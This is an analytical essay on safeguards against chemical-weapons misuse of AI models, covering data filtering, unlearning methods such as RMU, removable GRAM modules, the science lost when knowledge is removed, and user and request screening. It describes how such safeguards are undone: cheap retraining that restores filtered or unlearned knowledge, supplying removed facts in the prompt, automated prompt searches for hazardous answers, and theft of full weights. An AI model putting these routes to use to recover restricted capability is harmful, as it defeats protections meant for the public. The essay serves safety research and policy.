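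Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins, on data with viral proteins removed. The models had between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. In the larger ones, the filtering made predictions about viral proteins clearly worse and left other predictions almost unchanged. As model size increased, the filtered models gained only about 36% of the improvement that unfiltered models made in predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but about 99% of the improvement for other proteins.

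Retraining on the missing proteins restored the lost performance in every model size tested. The most expensive case, recovering the largest model's general ability to predict viral sequences, took 12 to 20 hours on one advanced chip and cost $47 to $79. Larger models cost more to retrain. Small models recovered so quickly that the researchers could only put an upper limit on the cost.

These protein models are probably a better guide to specialised chemistry software than any chatbot. They are small, researchers often publish their weights, and the removed data is easy to recognise. Biology developers already use this safeguard. The training data for the protein model ESM3-open excluded many viral proteins, and the data for the genetic model Evo 2 excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. A toxicity predictor trained without the most toxic compounds might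 regain the missing ability just as easily, provided that someone could obtain the missing measurements.

Developers may be able to make retraining harder. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed medical documents from the training data. After every 50 normal training steps, they used some of the removed documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. Their largest model, with about a billion parameters, needed 20 times as much retraining as a model whose data had only been filtered, and about nine times as much as one whose data had been filtered by token.

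The filtered model needed about 100,000 tokens of medical text to match the unfiltered one. The protected model needed about 20 times as much, but that was still only 2.1 million tokens, or about a hundredth of 1% of its original training data. These figures can't be compared directly with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because the test only required the model to predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered model did, and a model may regain the style of a subject before it regains the facts. When retraining ended, the protected model still did worse on medical questions than the filtered one, but no better or worse than the token-filtered model.

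The protection also grew with model size, from about three times that of filtering alone in a model with 113 million parameters to 20 times in the largest. If that trend continued in models hundreds of times larger, the cost could become a real obstacle, but nobody has published a test at that scale.

### When the missing information is in the prompt

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats, each based on the summary of a scientific paper. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary, because they lacked particular facts but could still read and reason.

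An agent that can search the web could find documents that were filtered out of its training data, so filtering protects least when the information is easy to find. O'Brien and colleagues note that in that case a person could run the same search, and the model probably adds little. This argument is convincing when the user needs a single fact from a single page, but it is weaker when the user has found a dozen technical papers and needs help understanding them, because explanation is a large part of what a chatbot offers.

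Another method, circuit breaking, disrupts a trained model's internal processing of hazardous subjects. Models protected this way resisted answering even when given the relevant passage, and combining circuit breaking with filtering gave the broadest protection. No combination withstood both retraining and being given relevant documents.

For hosted models, the ability to use supplied documents can be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could train one filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive material for trusted users only. A chemist at a defence laboratory could then get full answers from the same model that gives the public incomplete ones. Rathi and Radford propose a related arrangement in which the public gets the filtered model and approved users get a fully capable one. The developer could create the second model by teaching the missing material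 to a copy of the first, instead of training it from scratch. Either arrangement would require the provider to check who its users are.

### What carries over to chemistry

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that removed only dangerous chemistry from a large language model. Anthropic's test combined chemistry with information about other weapons, and the later studies used biology or medicine. The models were also small by current standards. Reflection AI's Beam has more than 70 times as many parameters as the largest models in *Deep Ignorance*.

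Filtering has so far worked better as models get larger, but Rathi and Radford warn that this trend might reverse in much larger models, which could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. Such a model might also work out missing facts from the chemistry it still knows. The experiments with filtered medical data don't show whether it could, because the models tested were too small to do much reasoning of that kind.

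O'Brien and colleagues suggest why filtering worked for them when other researchers had less success using it against toxic language. They argue that scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the training data, so deleting that part leaves a real gap in the model's knowledge. A model can produce insults without specialised facts. If this explanation is right, filtering should work better for facts about listed warfare agents, which appear in few documents, than for general synthesis planning, which a model can learn from a huge number of harmless papers.

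Rathi and Radford acknowledge a similar problem in their method. Their classifier flags text about a subject, but the text that most improves a dangerous skill might not mention that subject. In chemistry, a paper on how to raise the yield of an ordinary reaction could help both drug makers and weapon makers. Any definition of hazardous content that covered such a paper would also cover medicinal chemistry.

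## Removing or isolating knowledge inside the model

Developers can filter data only before training, and each filtered dataset produces a model with one fixed set of knowledge. Developers can use unlearning to alter a model they have already trained, and removable modules to give different users different versions of a model.

### Unlearning and the WMDP test

Unlearning uses two sets of text. The "forget" set contains examples of the unwanted knowledge, and the "retain" set contains material the model should still handle well. The developer trains the model further to fail on the forget set while keeping its performance on the retain set.

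*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the WMDP test and an unlearning method to go with it. The conference version has 3,668 questions, of which about one in nine concern chemistry and the rest biology and cybersecurity. An earlier version had 412 chemistry questions, and the largest category among them was general knowledge, with 130.

The method, called RMU, works on a model's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next as the model reads. When the text is hazardous, training pushes these numbers towards a large multiple of a fixed random direction, **u**, which later layers cannot use. When the text is harmless, training keeps the numbers close to those of the original model. The training process tries to make this total as small as possible:

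average ‖new activations − c·**u**‖² on the forget set + α × average ‖new activations − original activations‖² on the retain set

Here c sets how large the disruption is, and α sets how much weight the developer gives to preserving the model's other abilities.

Li and colleagues tested an early version of their method on a model with seven billion parameters. Accuracy fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the cybersecurity questions, both close to chance. On a broad exam of general knowledge, it fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The model kept its knowledge of college-level biology and computer science but lost much of what it knew about introductory virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the hazardous material.

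The researchers did not try to make the model unlearn chemistry. They considered the chemistry questions useful for measuring hazards, but were less certain that removing the knowledge would justify the harm to the model's general abilities. The virology result suggests a possible reason for their doubt, since the fields closest to weapons chemistry include toxicology and medicinal chemistry.

### Suppressed knowledge and absent knowledge

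A model that fails a test may lack the knowledge, or the knowledge may still be in its weights but no longer reach its answers. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, distinguished these cases by retraining unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts and then asking about others. The retraining material did not contain the answers to those other questions, so any that came back must have still been in the weights. For knowledge from pretraining, they recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy with every unlearning method they tested, provided the unlearning had left the model's other abilities largely intact.

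Suppressed knowledge can even return by accident. In *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025), researchers made a model unlearn news articles, then trained it on general questions and answers to repair its conversational ability. This training also restored its memory of the articles, although the new data probably contained none of them. A company that adapted a chemistry model for its customers after unlearning might restore the suppressed knowledge in the same way.

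More recent results are mostly similar. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that none of the well-known methods it tested could prevent a model from relearning hazardous biology. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), the methods that looked best before retraining tended to be the ones whose effects retraining reversed most. Two of them, including RMU, had lowered a model's accuracy on the forgotten questions to near chance, but retraining raised it by 27 to 28 percentage points. Another method had damaged the model so badly that its general accuracy was 26% before retraining and 55% after, so its poor score on hazardous questions was little evidence of what it had forgotten.

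Some newer methods resist retraining better. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares a standard method with a strengthened version on the biology part of WMDP. After retraining on 60 examples, the model scored 63% with the standard method and 36% with the strengthened one. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also reports less recovery of removed knowledge, in both biology and cybersecurity. But a determined person could retrain on far more than 60 examples.

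Unlearning is more useful for hosted models, because most users cannot retrain them. Li and colleagues ran an automated search for prompts that would extract hazardous answers. The search succeeded against the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but it still produced gibberish against the unlearned model after more than seven hours. They used only one question from each subject, so the test is suggestive at best. They acknowledged that their method does not stop people from retraining a model after downloading its weights.

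### How GRAM separates knowledge during training

It may be easier to keep knowledge separate from the start than to find and remove it later. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, designed a method in which only a designated group of weights learns from dangerous text. The developer can then delete that group. Gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a method from the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic, extends the idea to several subjects that the developer can remove independently. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe how it works:

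1. Before training, the developer adds extra neurons to every layer of the model and groups them by subject. Each group is a module.
2. The developer labels the training text as general or as belonging to one of the dual-use subjects.
3. When the model trains on general text, the general weights learn. The developer sometimes switches on a random module as well, so that the general weights work well with or without it.
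4. When the model trains on dual-use text, the general weights and the matching module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the result, while the developer freezes the general weights for some or all of these updates. The other modules stay off.
5. After training, the developer keeps or deletes each module.

Knowledge of virology, for example, builds up mainly in the virology module because most of the learning from virology papers happens there. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the simplest case, in which training on dual-use text never changes the general weights. But in the main experiment, it changed them about half the time, so some dual-use knowledge can remain in the general weights after the developer deletes the module. Freezing them more often isolates the subject better but can make the full model worse at it.

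### Sixteen versions from one training run

The main experiment used four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. The output of each modified layer is a sum:

output = general part + m₁ × virology + m₂ × cybersecurity + m₃ × nuclear physics + m₄ × code

Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off, so four modules give 2⁴ = 16 possible versions. To get the same sixteen by filtering, a developer would have to train sixteen models.

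The main comparison measured five of the sixteen versions, one with every module off and four with a single module on. The other eleven depend on modules working together, and the evidence for that is encouraging. With all four modules on, the model predicted virology text as well as it did with only the virology module on, even though it had never trained with all four on.

A developer who wanted to control only chemistry would need one module, which would give two versions of the model, so GRAM would replace two training runs rather than sixteen. Dividing chemistry into several modules, perhaps one for toxicity and another for synthesis, would save more training runs but would require a workable boundary between them.

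### How well the knowledge stays out

Roland and colleagues measured how well their models predicted text and converted each result into a compute ratio, which compares a model with an ordinary one trained on all the data. A ratio of 0.5 means the model predicts a subject as well as the ordinary model did halfway through its training, and a ratio of 1 means it does as well as the finished model.

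The researchers first tried GRAM on a small model, with 26 million parameters, trained on two million computer-written children's stories. They put four of the stories' 48 topics in removable modules. They compared GRAM with filtering the training data and with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to make its predictions on forbidden text as uncertain as possible. They also took a model trained on filtered data and taught it the missing topics, either by retraining a whole copy or by adding an adapter, a small set of extra weights.

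| Method | General topics | Restricted topics kept | Restricted topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Filtered model, then a retrained copy | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Filtered model, then an adapter | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

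GRAM scored close to filtering in every column. Unlearning looked somewhat weaker at first and failed almost completely after retraining. The last two methods had the lowest scores on removed topics, but they also did worse on general topics, so part of the apparent removal may reflect a weaker model. Even the filtered models scored 0.78 on topics they had never seen, because predicting a children's story mostly requires knowing ordinary language.

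The second experiment trained models with 800 million parameters on real scientific papers, web text and code. Each dual-use subject supplied about 40 million tokens, compared with 16 billion tokens of general text. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering, with little loss of general performance. As before, retraining reversed most of MaxEnt's effect but much less of the effect of GRAM or filtering.

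Roland and colleagues then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to five billion parameters. At every size, GRAM's results on the removed subjects were close to those of filtering. As the models grew, the reduced versions fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on those subjects and became harder to retrain. But the retraining always used about half a million tokens per subject. By a rough calculation, that was more than a fifth of the original training text on each subject for the smallest model and only about 0.2% for the largest. Some of the added resistance to retraining may therefore come from giving the imagined attacker less text relative to the original training.

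The compute ratio is also an incomplete measure of safety. Roland and colleagues point out that larger models were still better in absolute terms at the subjects removed from them, so a large reduced model could give more dangerous help than a small unrestricted one. A regulator concerned about that help should measure it directly.

GRAM's advantage over filtering was clearest when the researchers removed the labels from half of the training data. Filtering treated unlabelled text as general, so the filtered model still learned the restricted subjects, with a compute ratio of 0.85 on them. GRAM trained on unlabelled text with all its modules on, and its ratio was 0.60 after the developer deleted the modules. This is likely because a module that has learned virology from labelled papers also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled ones.

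### Would it work for chemistry?

Nobody has reported training a GRAM module for chemistry. Virology is perhaps the closest of the four subjects to chemistry, but it has its own specialist literature, which makes it easier to label. The Lisp programming language, used as a stand-in for specialised code, is even easier to recognise.

Good performance with missing labels is some reason for optimism about chemistry, where labelling a whole corpus would be hard. But the researchers removed labels regardless of the text's content, whereas labelling mistakes in chemistry would probably follow a pattern. For example, a classifier would probably label every paper on improving ordinary reactions as general. The general weights would then learn from all of them, and deleting the module would not remove that skill.

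Anthropic acknowledges that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with other knowledge to separate cleanly. As with filtering, facts about listed warfare agents would probably be easier to isolate than synthesis planning.

Other uncertainties apply to every subject. The largest model in the experiments had about a hundredth as many parameters as Beam, and the researchers trained only one model per method at each of the two largest sizes. They measured text prediction, which usually tracks performance on practical tasks, but they did not test whether a reduced version gives people less help. They also do not know whether post-training would strengthen or weaken the separation.

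GRAM is still at the research stage. GovAI's August 2026 survey, *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, lists data filtering and post-training techniques as the two current practices that act on the model itself. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models and says it is not sure it ever will.

### A reduced version for the public and a full one for laboratories

If GRAM worked for chemistry, a provider could serve the reduced version to the public and switch on the chemistry module for vetted laboratories. Li and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement in 2024, with an unlearned model for ordinary users and the original for approved ones. GRAM's reduced version would be more resistant to retraining than an unlearned model. Each subject also has its own switch, so a toxicology laboratory could get the chemistry module without the cybersecurity one.

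A developer could also delete the module and publish the rest as an open-weight model. In July 2026, Anthropic said it was not advocating a ban on open-weight models as a category and called for safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. In the same statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited GRAM as one promising way to make open-weight models safer, according to *GRAM momentum edition*, a newsletter from AE Studio, which developed the method.

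The main alternative, described earlier, is to train one filtered model and then teach the removed material to a separate copy. Roland and colleagues tested this on the 800-million-parameter model and found that it performed about as well as GRAM, whether they retrained a whole copy or added an adapter. Running a whole copy for every subject is expensive, but adapters are small and can share one filtered model.

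Each approach has practical advantages:

| | GRAM | Filter first, then teach a copy or add an adapter |
|---|---|---|
| When the developer must choose the subjects | Before training | Material to filter out before training; what to teach back can wait |
| What the public version has learned from | All the text, although most dual-use learning goes into the modules | Only text that passed the filter |
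| Combining several subjects | Worked well in the one reported test | Adapters interfered with each other |
| Half the labels missing | Removal still worked fairly well | Removal was much weaker |

For chemistry alone, filtering first may be the better choice. There are no other subjects to combine, and the public model never trains on the material the filter catches. GRAM is more attractive if the developer wants to control many subjects or can label only part of the data. An adapter may also be too small to absorb a very large body of specialist text, in which case the developer would have to retrain a full copy of the model.

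The reduced version of a model under either approach can still use documents that a user supplies, as a filtered model can. In an online discussion of Roland and colleagues' work, one reply to this objection was that the developer of a closed model could monitor those documents, and that reading millions of tokens takes extra computing power. Only the point about computing power applies to an open-weight model.

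### If someone steals the full version

A thief who copied the full version could use its chemistry module without the provider's filters or user checks. If the thief published the weights, anyone with suitable hardware could run them, and the restrictions on the public version would protect only against people who did not find the stolen one.

A developer that hosts a single unrestricted model already has full weights that someone could steal, so adding a reduced version for the public does not increase the risk of theft. The fair comparison is with a developer that filters its data and never makes a full version. It has no dangerous copy to lose, but it also cannot offer one to a laboratory working on antidotes.

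The module would need as much protection as the full model. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, each module had 49 million parameters, about 6% as many as the main model. If a developer had published the model without the module as open weights, a thief would need only the module to rebuild the full model. The same is true of an adapter that works with a published model.

The cheapest way to run GRAM is to keep every module on the same machines and switch modules on for each approved customer, but a break-in at any of those machines could expose every module. A provider could instead keep the chemistry module on a few closely guarded servers and let laboratories use it remotely. This would cost more and give laboratories less control over their confidential work, but it would leave far fewer copies to steal than giving each laboratory its own.

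## What science loses when chemical knowledge is removed

Filtering, unlearning and removable modules all deliberately make a model worse at something. How much science loses depends on how useful the model was to chemists, and on how much of that usefulness is removed along with the dangerous knowledge.

### Measured benefits

The best evidence of a benefit comes from laboratories that tested models' suggestions. *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026) reports a test of recipes for solid materials written by chemists and by language models. For known materials, 83% of the chemists' recipes and 75% of the models' worked, with margins of eight and nine points. For new materials, 17% of the chemists' recipes and 22% of the models' worked, again with wide margins. The researchers then shared the results with both sides, but neither clearly improved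 in a second round. The joint effort did produce one new material, an oxide of barium and platinum with a previously unknown type of structure.

On this evidence, language models write recipes about as well as chemists do. The experiment did not compare laboratories with and without a model, so it can't show how many discoveries the models added. The paper also notes that AI has greatly sped up the prediction of new materials, while discovery has lagged behind. The number of predicted materials is therefore a poor measure of benefit.

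The Chemma case described earlier is also a laboratory result, in which the chemists found conditions that gave a 67% yield of the purified product. They used Chemma alongside a separate optimisation program, so both contributed to the result, and we can't tell from a single case how long the chemists would have taken without them. Kumar and colleagues rank this kind of experiment above scores on past reactions, such as Chemma's 72.2% on a standard retrosynthesis test.

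The evidence on toxicity prediction is weaker. The 87% accuracy cited by the OPCW working group comes from comparing predictions with existing animal test results, and does not directly measure how well the predictions protect patients. OpenAI's medicinal chemistry scores come from its own tests of its models on written problems. Claims that AI will cut years from drug development are forecasts that none of these results test.

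These benefits depend on different parts of chemistry. Recipes for solid materials have little to do with poisons, but a toxicity predictor has to learn from data on poisonous compounds. A developer who removed that data could ruin toxicity predictors without affecting tools that suggest recipes for solid materials.

### How closely the knowledge is tied together

When a developer removes a given amount of dangerous ability from a model, how much ordinary ability the model loses depends on entanglement, the overlap between dangerous and ordinary knowledge.

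*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) gives three reasons why language models mix harmless and harmful knowledge. First, harmless and harmful texts use the same technical words and notation, including chemical equations. Second, a model's early layers process both kinds of text in much the same way, and the difference in purpose appears mainly in the later layers. Third, a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so concepts overlap and changing the weights for one disturbs others.

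Ronchetti's method tries to get around this by protecting harmless knowledge mathematically. It first runs the model on harmless questions from the dual-use field and finds the main directions, V, in which the model's activations lie. It then filters every change to the weights, ΔW, so that the change in a layer's output for an activation h is:

change = ΔW (I − VVᵀ) h

If h lies entirely along the protected directions, the expression in brackets maps it to zero, so the output stays the same. The protected directions took up only about 8% of the dimensions in the layers Ronchetti edited, which seemed to leave plenty of room for removing hazardous knowledge.

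Ronchetti tested the method on hazardous cybersecurity questions and reports that whenever a model's hazardous score fell substantially, its general-knowledge score fell too. At the main setting, the hazardous scores of three of the four models fell by about two points at most. On the fourth, IBM's Granite, one version of the method cut the hazardous score from 38.4% to 28.1%, close to guessing, but it also cut the score on a broad exam of general knowledge from 52.4% to 32.3%.

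Results from other fields are less discouraging. The table shows how much of each ability disappeared, after subtracting the 25% that guessing would score on multiple-choice tests:

| Experiment | Hazardous ability removed | Ordinary ability lost | Measure of ordinary ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, unlearning biology | 89% | 4% | Broad exam |
| *Mark, Don't Erase*, unlearning biology | 80% | 28% | Virology questions without answer options |
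| Ronchetti, unlearning cybersecurity in Granite | 77% | 73% | Broad exam |
| Chen and colleagues, filtering weapons text | 33% | No significant loss | Several subjects, including ordinary chemistry |

The rows cover different models and methods, so they can't be used to rank the fields. The first two rows both apply the same basic method, RMU, to biology, and much of the gap between them probably comes from what the researchers measured. The broad exam has 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, and only 166 of those questions are about virology. A model that went from answering every virology question correctly to guessing on all of them would lose only about 0.9 points overall. A developer can therefore remove a model's knowledge of a whole speciality and still report almost no loss of general ability.

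*Mark, Don't Erase* also measured the overlap inside a model by reducing the model's internal response to each question to a point on a two-dimensional map. The region that held 90% of the hazardous biology questions also held 43% of the ordinary virology questions. The map leaves out most of the 5,120 numbers in each response, so the model may separate the two groups better than the map shows. Still, a method that acted on the whole region would also affect a lot of ordinary virology.

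The unlearned models in this experiment almost never refused a question and usually gave wrong answers instead. One unlearning method cut correct answers on ordinary virology from 34.3% to 5.4%. A student would know to look elsewhere after a refusal but may believe a confident wrong answer. Some of the wrong answers to hazardous questions still contained information that could help someone cause harm.

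Filtering has so far done less damage than unlearning, most clearly in the biology experiment by O'Brien and colleagues. A filtered model can build its ordinary knowledge from the remaining text, whereas unlearning has to break something the model has already learned. The unlearning results therefore do not show how much damage every capability restriction would do.

### Weapons text, toxicology and general reactions

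Nobody appears to have measured how closely hazardous and useful knowledge are linked in each area of chemistry. But removing text about weapons almost certainly harms science least, removing toxicology harms it more, and removing the chemistry of ordinary reactions harms it most.

Science loses least when the text removed is specifically about chemical weapons. There is relatively little of it, and few people other than defence researchers, inspectors and historians need a model to know the technical details. Chen and colleagues removed such text without significant harm to the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry, but most of the hazardous knowledge remained.

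Toxicology is much harder to give up. Nerve agents block an enzyme that the body needs to control nerve signals. Many pesticides act on the same enzyme, as do some drugs for Alzheimer's disease. A paper on treating farm workers poisoned by pesticides therefore also explains a good deal about how a nerve agent kills. Removing that literature would hurt doctors and drug developers. It could also make the model more dangerous to ordinary users, because it might no longer warn someone who is about to mix two cleaning products that together give off a poisonous gas.

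Science would lose the most from the removal of general reaction chemistry. Chemma's success depended on it, and so does nearly all computer-aided synthesis planning. It is also the hardest to remove effectively because so many papers cover the same skills. A filter can remove a fact that appears in only ten documents by catching all ten, but if 100,000 papers each explain a little about choosing reaction conditions, a model could probably still learn the skill after a developer deleted half of them. The developer would have to delete most of the subject to have much effect, and few chemists would want the resulting model.

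Leaving text out of a model's training data clearly affects the model. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* reports that accuracy in chemistry falls sharply on research published after a model's training data ends. This is only a rough guide to the effect of filtering, since newer research may also be harder or less widely discussed. But it suggests that a model can't easily reason its way to findings it has never seen.

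In the discussion under *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (O'Brien, 2026), one critic argued that a model could reconstruct a forbidden method from general science. The critic thought developers could prevent this only by removing all physics and chemistry or by crippling the model's ability to solve problems. If more capable future models can do this, removing weapons text will still sacrifice little useful science, but it will become less and less effective.

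### Jerry Wei's case against filtering

The best-known argument that filtering has too many drawbacks comes from Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic. In a post on X, probably in early 2026, he explained why the company, after looking into filtering for chemical and biological weapons, decided not to rely on it.

Filtering is attractive, Wei wrote, because if a model knew little about dangerous subjects, it would matter much less whether users got past its safeguards or thieves stole its weights. But he reported that removing only text directly about these weapons had a fairly small effect on what the models could do, and that broader filtering gave mixed results. He thought more research might have improved those results, but probably only by removing a very wide range of biology and chemistry, and he doubted that the reduction in risk would be worth the loss to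 the life sciences. He also expected filtering to become less useful as models do more of their own research with tools. He allowed that the balance could be different for other threats, particularly in subjects with little legitimate use.

This fits the pattern expected from the three kinds of text. Narrow filtering does little harm because it removes little that legitimate users need, but it may be a weak safeguard because the model keeps its general chemistry skills.

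Some people discussing the post online found it hard to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier publication, which had given them a favourable impression of filtering. The two accounts may differ less than they seem to, because Chen and colleagues' 33% reduction was a fall of about three percentage points on the hazardous questions, which could fairly be called small. Wei may also have been describing larger models or harder tests, but Anthropic has not published enough about the later work to tell.

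A co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, the biology experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, replied that Wei's account was useful but that the field needed more evidence before changing its mind. The co-author asked how carefully Anthropic had built its filter, whether the tests resembled textbook questions or realistic work, and whether Anthropic had run all the experiments or partly extrapolated from simpler ones. What Anthropic had put in place of the deleted text also mattered. *Deep Ignorance* had avoided most of the damage to ordinary knowledge by replacing the flagged documents with extra general biology.

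Replacing deleted weapons text with harmless chemistry should work reasonably well, because plenty of it is available. This would help less with toxicology. If a developer replaces a deleted paper on nerve poisons with one on polymers, the model still won't learn the toxicology in the deleted paper.

The co-author also argued that most people don't need expert knowledge of dangerous subjects. A model whose knowledge of these fields stopped at about the first year of a doctorate might serve more than 99% of users well, while registered scientists could use a version with the missing material added back. According to a comment under O'Brien's post, the British MP Sarah Edwards raised a similar point at a hearing in October 2026, asking why models need training on everything if public bodies will use them for specific tasks.

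The 99% estimate is a guess, and it measures the share of users rather than the share of benefits. A small number of researchers could account for much of a model's value to chemistry. But if those researchers can register for the full version, the loss to science is mainly the inconvenience of registering and whatever people who fail to qualify would have discovered.

Wei and the co-author disagree partly because they have different products in mind. Anthropic hosts its models, so it can screen requests and answers, and Wei preferred that approach because the company can update it quickly. Filtering would add only a second layer of protection and would make the model less useful to every user. A developer that publishes its weights can't screen anything once they are released, so the co-author thought filtering still deserved investment for open-weight models, even if a company like Anthropic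 could reasonably do without it. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping its models useful to scientists, which is another reason to publish Wei's findings, though it doesn't make them wrong.

One participant also claimed that Anthropic had filtered some weapons material out of Claude Opus 4's training data and that the model was still not clearly below the company's risk threshold. The participant gave no source, so the claim is unverified.

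### What search tools change

Wei's remark about tools may be the most important part of his argument in the long run. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues had answered the web search objection by pointing out that users could search for themselves.

By autumn 2026 O'Brien no longer found that answer convincing. He wrote that he had based his view too much on the chatbots of summer 2025. He knows how to program, yet he still gains enormously from AI agents that automate his experiments around the clock, so access to the same information evidently did not make the agents redundant. He now considers filtering alone insufficient for open-weight models and worries that his earlier work made filtering look too promising.

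His example comes from programming, where an agent can carry out the whole task on a computer. In chemistry, a person or a machine still has to handle the materials, so an agent with a search tool should add less. How much less depends on progress in automated laboratories.

If search lets an attacker recover what a filter removed, it lets a toxicologist recover it too. Wei's two main complaints, that filtering would badly damage science and that tools would make it ineffective, therefore weaken each other to some extent. If search restored everything, filtering would be useless but would do almost no harm to science.

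Search can partly replace knowledge removed from a model, but it is much better at supplying a missing fact than years of background. A model without weapons text could look up most of what it lacked, while a model without reaction chemistry might find the right paper and misinterpret it. If so, narrow filtering does little harm to research but offers little protection against a user with search tools. Broad filtering makes the model lastingly less useful to both legitimate and malicious users.

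A provider could stop a hosted model from opening certain documents. But another participant in the discussion of Wei's post argued that a provider able to monitor a model's research that closely might not need the filter. This is a fair objection for hosted models as long as nobody steals the weights, but it doesn't apply to open-weight models, whose users choose which documents to supply.

### Who bears the loss

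An average loss across all users would hide large differences between them.

Students would probably lose little if a developer removed only weapons text, since no ordinary chemistry course depends on it. Removing toxicology would affect them more, because they are the least able to notice a wrong answer and need safety warnings the most.

Small laboratories have more to lose than large ones. A university group or a young company may rely on a general chatbot because it can't afford specialised software or staff who know how to train models. If the chatbot becomes worse at toxicology, the laboratory may not find out until it has spent months on a compound that a better model would have predicted to be toxic.

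Large drug companies can make up for the loss by retraining an open-weight model on their own test results. In the biology experiments described earlier, restoring filtered knowledge took tens of dollars of computing for someone who already had the right documents. Restricting public models could therefore widen the gap between large firms and everyone else. Broad filtering would most affect people who have neither the data nor the expertise to undo it, including most honest users and most amateurs with bad intentions.

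Removing chemical knowledge is awkward for poison centres because they need facts about rare poisons quickly. A well-funded centre that had prepared in advance could connect a filtered model to its own reference works, but this would not help a doctor in a rural hospital who asked a public chatbot about symptoms that nobody there had seen before.

Defence researchers and treaty inspectors need the material that even the narrowest filter removes, so they could lose more per person than any other group. Their loss is also the easiest to prevent if an unfiltered version of the model exists, because there are few of them, most work for governments or recognised institutions, and a provider could identify them fairly easily. An academic who studies antidotes without a government contract might find it much harder to prove a need for access.

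### An experiment to measure the loss

Most of the uncertainty about cost comes from a missing experiment, and a research group could run it without handling dangerous knowledge. The group could choose a harmless family of compounds, such as a class of dyes, to stand in for chemical weapons. It would then train five models from scratch that differed only in their data:

1. One model would learn from everything.
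2. One would lose the text specifically about the chosen compounds.
3. One would also lose the text about their properties and effects, as a stand-in for toxicology.
4. One would also lose the papers on the reactions used to make them.
5. One would lose a random selection of chemistry papers as large as the fourth model's loss, to show how much of the damage came simply from having less chemistry to learn from.

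The group would replace deleted text with harmless text of equal length, so that every model trains on the same amount. A participant in the discussion of Wei's post estimated that training a six-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens costs about $20,000. The five models would therefore cost about $100,000, but models this small may be too weak to show the losses that matter in much larger ones.

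The tests would have to closely examine subjects related to the removed one. *ConceptGuard* (2026) offers a useful design, pairing 2,583 harmful items with 2,583 harmless ones about the same 68 dual-use concepts to test whether a method removes the harmful knowledge and keeps the harmless. Its most common subjects are cybersecurity, social engineering and disinformation, so chemists would have to write their own pairs. They would also have to check that the answers were correct. Ronchetti's method kept nearly perfect scores on the harmless half of such pairs, but those scores only recorded whether the model answered instead of refusing.

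Written questions would not be enough, because laboratory tests give much better evidence. Chemists could follow recipes from each model without knowing which model wrote them. Search tools could be switched on for half of the recipes to show how much of the loss a search can repair.

The group would need to test about 325 recipes from each model in the laboratory to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 75% to 65%. If the margins in the materials study are standard errors, its researchers tested only about two dozen recipes for known materials from each side in the first round. A trial of that size would detect only a very large loss, and a developer could easily mistake its result for proof that removing the knowledge had done no harm.

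## Leaving the knowledge in place and controlling answers and users

A developer that leaves its model's knowledge of chemistry intact can still give a toxicologist a full answer, but it has to decide who else should get one. The provider of a hosted model can make that decision at sign-in, when a question arrives, while the model is replying, before the answer is sent, and in later reviews of the account. It has different evidence about the user's intentions at each point, but it never has enough to be certain of them.

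### From sign-in to account review

Controls on users start with identity checks. An ordinary account may need only an email address and a payment card, neither of which reveals what its owner is planning. False identities are also easy to create. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that people who copy a model's abilities without permission often use thousands of fake accounts. Checking an institution and its named staff tells the provider much more, although a real job at a laboratory doesn't guarantee good intentions.

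The provider then screens the question, usually with a classifier much smaller than the main model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company builds one. Anthropic writes rules that separate allowed requests from restricted ones, develops training data from those rules and trains the classifier on it. The company also sets the boundary cautiously, so the classifier blocks some requests that are very likely harmless. When the classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, the system sends it to Opus 5, a less capable model, in what Anthropic calls a fallback.

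A classifier can assess the subject and wording of a request but not its purpose. If a question passes the classifier, the model may still refuse it because of its training. The model can take the whole conversation into account and ask what the work is for, but it can't check the reply. *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a first-hand account of a vaccine-design question that ran into safeguards, asks whether a model could deduce that a user means well. The model would have to judge from the user's words, which a dishonest person can copy. Anthropic's report on attempted biological misuse, quoted by Common Dreams, warns that sophisticated users rely on the dual-use nature of biology for "plausible deniability".

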